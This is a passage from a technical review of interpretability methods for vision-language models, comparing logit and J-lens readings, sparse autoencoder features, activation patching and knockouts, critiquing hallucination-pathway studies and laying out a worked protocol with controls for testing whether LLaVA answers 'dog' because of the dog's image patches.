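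Mann and colleagues then removed the neurons with the most weight in a sparse version of the LLaVA probe. These neurons aren't SAE features. Removing five of them lowered accuracy by 2 points on 200 questions and by 8.3 points on the subset that asked the model to identify an object. Removing five random neurons did not change accuracy. The researchers conclude that LLaVA concentrates reliability in a few late neurons, but 2 points on 200 questions is a net loss of only four answers. No single neuron changed accuracy by more than half a point, although one figure caption contradicts this by giving a mean drop of about 30% for single neurons.

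SAE studies of errors have mostly tried to correct them. *NeuronEye* (2026) describes two methods, SAVE and SSL, that look for feature directions linked to hallucination and suppress them throughout the answer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares an SAE for a text model with one adapted to the VLM built from it, to find features changed by training on images. It then removes or steers those linked to tasks such as reading text and judging spatial relations. Neither approach measures how often the model answers wrongly when the right information is present. A feature might be linked to hallucination because the visual detail is missing and the model guesses. It might also be linked because the guess overrides a detail the model had encoded, and suppressing the feature could help in both cases.

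## Combining the methods to check a finding

Researchers often use a second method to check a finding from the first. This helps only if the second method could have given a different result when the first was wrong.

### When a second result adds evidence

Suppose a positive lens reading is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, and the same holds for a drop after knockout. If the two methods make unrelated errors, getting both results multiplies the odds of the claim by 4 × 4 = 16. If the second method always repeats the first one's result, the odds rise only by a factor of 4.

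Different lenses can share the same limits and biases. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all end with the same unembedding, so none of them can return a word outside the vocabulary, and all of them can favour common words. Lenses fitted on text can also share the biases of that text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) fitted J-lenses to Ministral-3-8B on either English or Chinese text and applied them to the same hidden states. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top words for 1–10% of prompts, depending on the layer, while an English and a Chinese lens gave different top words for 64–100%.

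When Qwen3.5-9B received a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. A researcher who refitted the English lens on more English text would get nearly the same readings and might wrongly conclude that the model works in English. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that methods can agree without any of them being right.

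Two measurements are more useful together when they measure different things. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compares the attention that real and hallucinated objects receive, then uses the logit lens on the image tokens to find differences in meaning between them. Of the two, only the logit lens uses the unembedding, so one can fail without the other. But neither intervenes in the model's computation, so even together they can't show what information the model used. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), a study of an attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, uses the lens and a probe to study a suppression effect in layers 15 to 18. It calls both results correlational because its code could not run activation patching on that model.

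Interventions can share an error too. Blocking attention to a dog's visual tokens and deleting those tokens both increase attention to the remaining tokens. If the extra attention to the text causes the drop in performance, both experiments will show that drop. Replacing the visual tokens with an average vector keeps their positions in place, so it is a better check on knockout than deleting them.

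Many interventions create hidden states unlike any that natural inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports this for a wide range of methods and shows that such states can activate normally inactive circuits. The model may then give the expected answer through computations it does not normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They gave four text models extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from an edited state to its nearest natural neighbours identified these false successes worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A test that kept later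 neurons within their natural range and checked whether the answer persisted did much better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00. But it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of this problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one optimised intervention on a grammar task. These results show that a check on the edited states alone, such as Zhang's norm band, can't rule out the problem, but they don't show how common it is in VLMs.

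### Patching first, then the lens

In a study of hallucination, Liu and colleagues used activation patching to find components in five VLMs and the logit lens to check them. They asked the models whether an object was in a photograph. When the object was absent, it was one that often appears in such scenes.

1. Add enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.
2. Restore one attention or MLP sublayer to its value from the clean run.
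3. Record how far this restores the logit of the right word minus the logit of the wrong word at the last position.
4. Compare the result between questions the model normally answers correctly and questions on which it hallucinates.

Components with a larger effect on correct answers form the "visual grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers form the "hallucination pathway". The researchers then decoded the last position after every layer on 200 questions, without adding noise, and measured how much each layer changed the same logit difference. In the table, a positive number means the layers moved the model towards the right word on average.

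| Model | Correct answers: grounding / hallucination layers | Hallucinated answers: grounding / hallucination layers | *p* for hallucinated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.62 / −0.68 | −0.79 / +0.46 | < 0.001 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +0.33 / +0.01 | −0.35 / +0.13 | 0.029 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.93 / −1.00 | −0.43 / +0.10 | 0.007 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.31 / −0.06 | −0.22 / +0.05 | < 0.001 |
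| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.14 / −0.29 | +0.23 / +0.29 | 0.43 |

Liu and colleagues predicted that the grounding layers would favour the right word on correct answers and the wrong word on hallucinated ones, and that the hallucination layers would do the opposite. They count four of the five models as matching this prediction. LLaVA's result is the weakest of the four, because its *p*-value would not remain significant after correction for five tests.

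They describe the lens result as independent of patching, which is only partly true. The lens used a separate sample of questions and an ordinary run, so the noise can't explain its result. But both methods use the same logit difference at the same position, and the changes across layers have to add up:

sum of changes = final logit difference − starting logit difference

The final difference is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If a layer strongly affects the answer, its contribution will therefore tend to change sign between right and wrong answers, even if the layer carries no visual information. The lens supports the claim that such layers affect the answer, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether they ground the answer in the image.

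The readings also fit poorly with the name "hallucination pathway". Layers that drive hallucination should move the model towards the wrong word while it hallucinates, but in all five models the pathway's layers moved it towards the right word on average. Perhaps these layers affect the answer mainly through later layers, and a layer-by-layer reading doesn't credit them with that indirect effect. The lens also measures a whole layer, while patching labels the attention and MLP sublayers separately.

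### The exception in Llama-3.2-Vision

Liu and colleagues attribute the result for Llama-3.2-Vision to its architecture. Visual information enters this model through cross-attention layers placed among the ordinary layers, and they argue that the model's layers therefore don't form the single sequence of predictions that the logit lens decodes.

That explanation is unconvincing. The cross-attention layers add their output to the same residual stream as every other layer, so the lens can decode the running sum after each one. On correct answers, the lens also showed a significant difference between this model's two sets of layers (*p* < 0.001). If the architecture prevented the comparison, it should have prevented it there too. The grounding layers also moved the model away from the right word on those answers, the opposite of the prediction.

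A small sample is a simpler explanation for the lack of significance. The model hallucinated on about 16% of the patching questions. At that rate, the 200 lens questions would include about 32 hallucinations, and the 95% interval for the effect size would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.3. This interval includes zero and an effect as large as LLaVA's −0.65. A larger set of hallucinated answers, or a second model with cross-attention, would better test the architectural explanation.

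Liu and colleagues also support their finding about the Llama pathway with an intervention. Halving the output of its 20 hallucination components reduced the share of absent objects the model accepted from 18.4% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Halving the output of random components instead raised the share by 7.2 points, so the reduction depends on which components are halved.

However, the nearly unchanged accuracy hides a cost. If half the questions concern objects that are present, as in the set used to choose the settings, then

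accuracy = ½ × (share of present objects accepted) + ½ × (share of absent objects rejected)

This implies that the model answered "yes" for 73.6% of the objects that were present, down from 88.0%. The intervention made the model answer "no" more often, whether or not the object was there. The same calculation gives drops in this rate of 2 to 14 points across the five models. The components may therefore favour "yes" in general rather than override visual evidence.

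So neither argument resolves the problem with the lens check for Llama. Patching and suppression show that the components affect Llama's answers, but both are interventions, and the researchers used patching to choose which components to suppress. What these components do in Llama remains uncertain.

### Reading first, then editing

Researchers can also read a model's internal states first to help decide where to intervene. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to find hallucinated objects, then edited them out of the visual tokens. The lens saves researchers from testing thousands of states, and the edit tests whether the model uses the information they found with it.

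Zahedi and colleagues give an example with Gemma-3-4B and text prompts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. With the J-lens, "Texas" appears at the word "Dallas" from about layer 7 and at the last position from layer 23. The researchers used J-lens directions to swap Texas for another state at each position.

| Where they made the swap | New state's capital, US questions | New country's capital, world questions |
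| --- | --- | --- |
| At the city | 92% | 98% |
| At the last position | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the state at the city token and not at the last position, although the lens finds it at both. The evidence at the city token is strong, but the failure at the last position is harder to interpret because their other experiments showed that J-lens directions are poor at setting what the model writes there. Copying the whole last-position activation vector from a question about another city did change the answer from layer 25 onwards. By then, the vector may encode the capital in a form that the J-lens swap doesn't alter.

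A gap between readable and usable information also appears during a VLM's training. Huang and Wang tracked a model as it was trained to align images with text. They found that concepts became readable early, but the model only later became reliable at selecting the concept a question was about.

An edit can also fail to confirm a correct reading, because other parts of the model can replace what the edit removes. Kim and colleagues found this for attention heads, and Cho and colleagues found it for some SAE features. If a reading selects one member of a redundant group, the researcher should remove the whole group before concluding that the model doesn't use that member.

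SAE features can also lead a researcher to the wrong part of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) distinguishes the patches where a feature is active from the patches that cause it to be active. The study trained SAEs on CLIP and inserted patches one by one into a blank image. The feature's activation returned much faster when patches were added in order of causal effect than in order of activation. A "dog" feature may therefore be active on a patch of lawn because of a dog elsewhere in the image.

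Any search for promising states will find some that look good by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the tokens, features or directions on one set of images and test them on another.

### Splitting a lens score into features

One method can also explain another's output. A lens gives the word "bug" a single score, whether the text is about insects or software. *Sparse Readout Prism* uses an SAE to find what contributes to that score.

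The unembedding has one row *w* for each word piece. He and colleagues train an SAE on these rows instead of on hidden states. It rebuilds each row as

*w* = *m* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *r*

where *m* is the average row, *d* a feature direction, *z* its strength in that row and *r* the part the SAE fails to rebuild. If *s* is the state after the lens has transformed and normalised it, the word's score is

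*s* · *w* = *s* · *m* + *z*₁(*s* · *d*₁) + *z*₂(*s* · *d*₂) + … + *s* · *r*

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. For a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and filed a report, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features contributed +20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features associated with software defects.

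To test the method more widely, He and colleagues compared the scores of word pairs in six language models. In 72–81% of cases, the features alone predicted the sign of the difference in scores, with an error of less than half that difference. The best alternative for each model did 9 to 17 percentage points worse. Using eight features per sense, they could also identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word with 89.9% accuracy in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 95.8% using the full state and 40.8% using shuffled training labels.

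The features can also show that two different words have much the same basis in the state. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words, the same feature contributed most to both words in 44% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B and 60–61% for Ministral.

However, this method isn't independent of the lens. It divides the lens score into parts, so if the lens gives "potato" for a patch that shows the word "couch", the features will explain "potato". The division also depends on the SAE, because two SAEs can rebuild the same score and divide it differently. When the researchers trained three SAEs with different random seeds, each recovered 72–75% of the related words that the other two agreed on.

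All this evidence comes from language models working on text. The calculation would also work at a visual token, but nobody has shown that the resulting features would describe the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gives an example of using one method to explain another inside VLMs, as it uses steering to name SAE features.

### A worked example

The following protocol is an illustration, not an established procedure. Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B receives a photograph of a dog on a lawn, next to a lead and a tennis ball. When asked what animal is in the picture, the model completes "It is a" with "dog". The claim to check is that it answers "dog" because of the patches showing the dog.

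The model could also have inferred the dog from the lead and the ball, or it may have encoded the dog at the dog's patches but taken its answer from elsewhere. These last two possibilities overlap, because a model that doesn't use the dog's patches must get its answer from other parts of the input. In the table, "scene context" means that the surroundings determine the answer and the dog's patches hold little clear information about a dog, while "present but unused" means that the patches do hold this information but the model doesn't use it to answer.

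| Test | The claim holds | Scene context | Present but unused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block attention to the dog's patches | "dog" becomes much less likely | little change | little change |
| Logit lens at the dog's patches | "dog" ranks higher there than elsewhere | "dog" ranks low, or equally high elsewhere | "dog" ranks higher there than elsewhere |
| Remove the SAE's "dog" features at those patches | "dog" becomes less likely | little change | little change, although the features were active |
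| Replace the dog with a cat in the photograph | the answer becomes "cat" | the answer stays "dog" | the answer stays "dog", although the lens now reads "cat" |

A researcher would run this on a few hundred photographs for which the model answers correctly. A person should outline the dog in each one, because choosing its patches by lens reading or SAE activation would bias the later tests. The selected tokens should include those immediately around the dog, since Neo and colleagues found they matter too.

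The knockout should stop every position outside the selection from attending to the selected tokens, in all layers. Blocking only the last position isn't enough because, as Abhinandan and colleagues note, tokens in between can pass the content on. The code should also check that it removed attention edges. Osaka and colleagues count an answer-side cut as applied only if the run removed at least one edge from an image token.

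With the logit lens, the researcher can compare the rank of "dog" at tokens inside and outside the outline, as Veikherman and colleagues did for the objects in their questions. Related words such as "puppy" should also count. Readings from the final layers matter less, because the repair experiments suggest that the text positions have usually received the relevant information by then.

The SAE should be trained on an early layer of the language model for the same reason, and its training data should include visual tokens. The researcher uses other photographs to identify the "dog" features, then subtracts them from the original states at the selected patches. This preserves the part of each state that the SAE can't reconstruct.

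Each test needs a control:

- **Random patches.** Repeat the knockout on groups of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture. With 99 random placements, a larger drop for the dog than for any of them gives a *p*-value of 0.01. Some groups should also receive about as much attention as the dog, as in the matched controls for attention heads.
- **The dog replaced.** Put a cat of similar size in the same place and leave the other pixels unchanged. This is the only test in the table that changes the answer's cause without editing the model's internal states, so it doesn't share the disturbance of the other interventions.
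- **A random dictionary.** Search an SAE with random feature directions for its best "dog" features and remove those too. Korznikov and colleagues found that such dictionaries can do surprisingly well on some tests. The trained features should have a clearly larger effect, and also a larger one than other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

The researcher should decide in advance how large a drop counts. If blocking attention to random patches causes as large a drop as blocking attention to the dog's patches, the knockout doesn't support the claim, whatever the other methods show. If the random dictionary does as well as the trained one, the patches may still matter, but the result gives no reason to attribute the effect to the named features.

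### What to conclude from mixed results

The three internal methods can give eight combinations of positive and negative results. Three of these combinations match the columns of the table above, and the other five are mixed.

| Knockout lowers "dog" | Lens reads "dog" | Removing SAE features lowers "dog" | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | no | The model needs the patches, but these features don't capture what it uses. Remove a larger group, or test the part the SAE fails to rebuild. |
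| yes | no | yes | The model needs the patches and uses the features, but the state isn't readable through the unembedding. Try LatentLens. |
| yes | no | no | The model needs something at the patches, but nothing yet shows that it is the dog. Rely on the replaced image. |
| no | yes | yes | The interventions conflict. Check that the knockout worked and that the SAE edit didn't add misleading content. |
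| no | no | yes | The features may have the wrong name, or the edit may cause general damage. Compare with the random dictionary before going further. |

The conflict in the fourth row is possible even if both interventions worked as intended. After a complete cut, the model may use the lead and the ball instead. If the patches remain but no longer look like a dog, it may rely on them and give a different answer. This would resemble Salazar and colleagues' object-naming results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

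Replacing the photograph can also give a different result from the knockout. If blocking the dog's patches has no effect but the cat photograph changes the answer to "cat", the model uses the animal's patches when they are available and can infer "dog" from the surroundings when they are blocked. The patches therefore help determine the normal answer but aren't necessary for it. To test this, the researcher can copy only the cat's visual tokens into the run on the dog photograph. If the answer changes to "cat", those tokens are enough to override the surroundings.

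The opposite conflict weakens the claim more. If the knockout makes "dog" less likely but the model still answers "dog" when the picture shows a cat, the drop probably came from the disturbance caused by the knockout or from scene information stored at those patches. The researcher could then claim that the model needs those tokens, but not that it answers "dog" because they show a dog.
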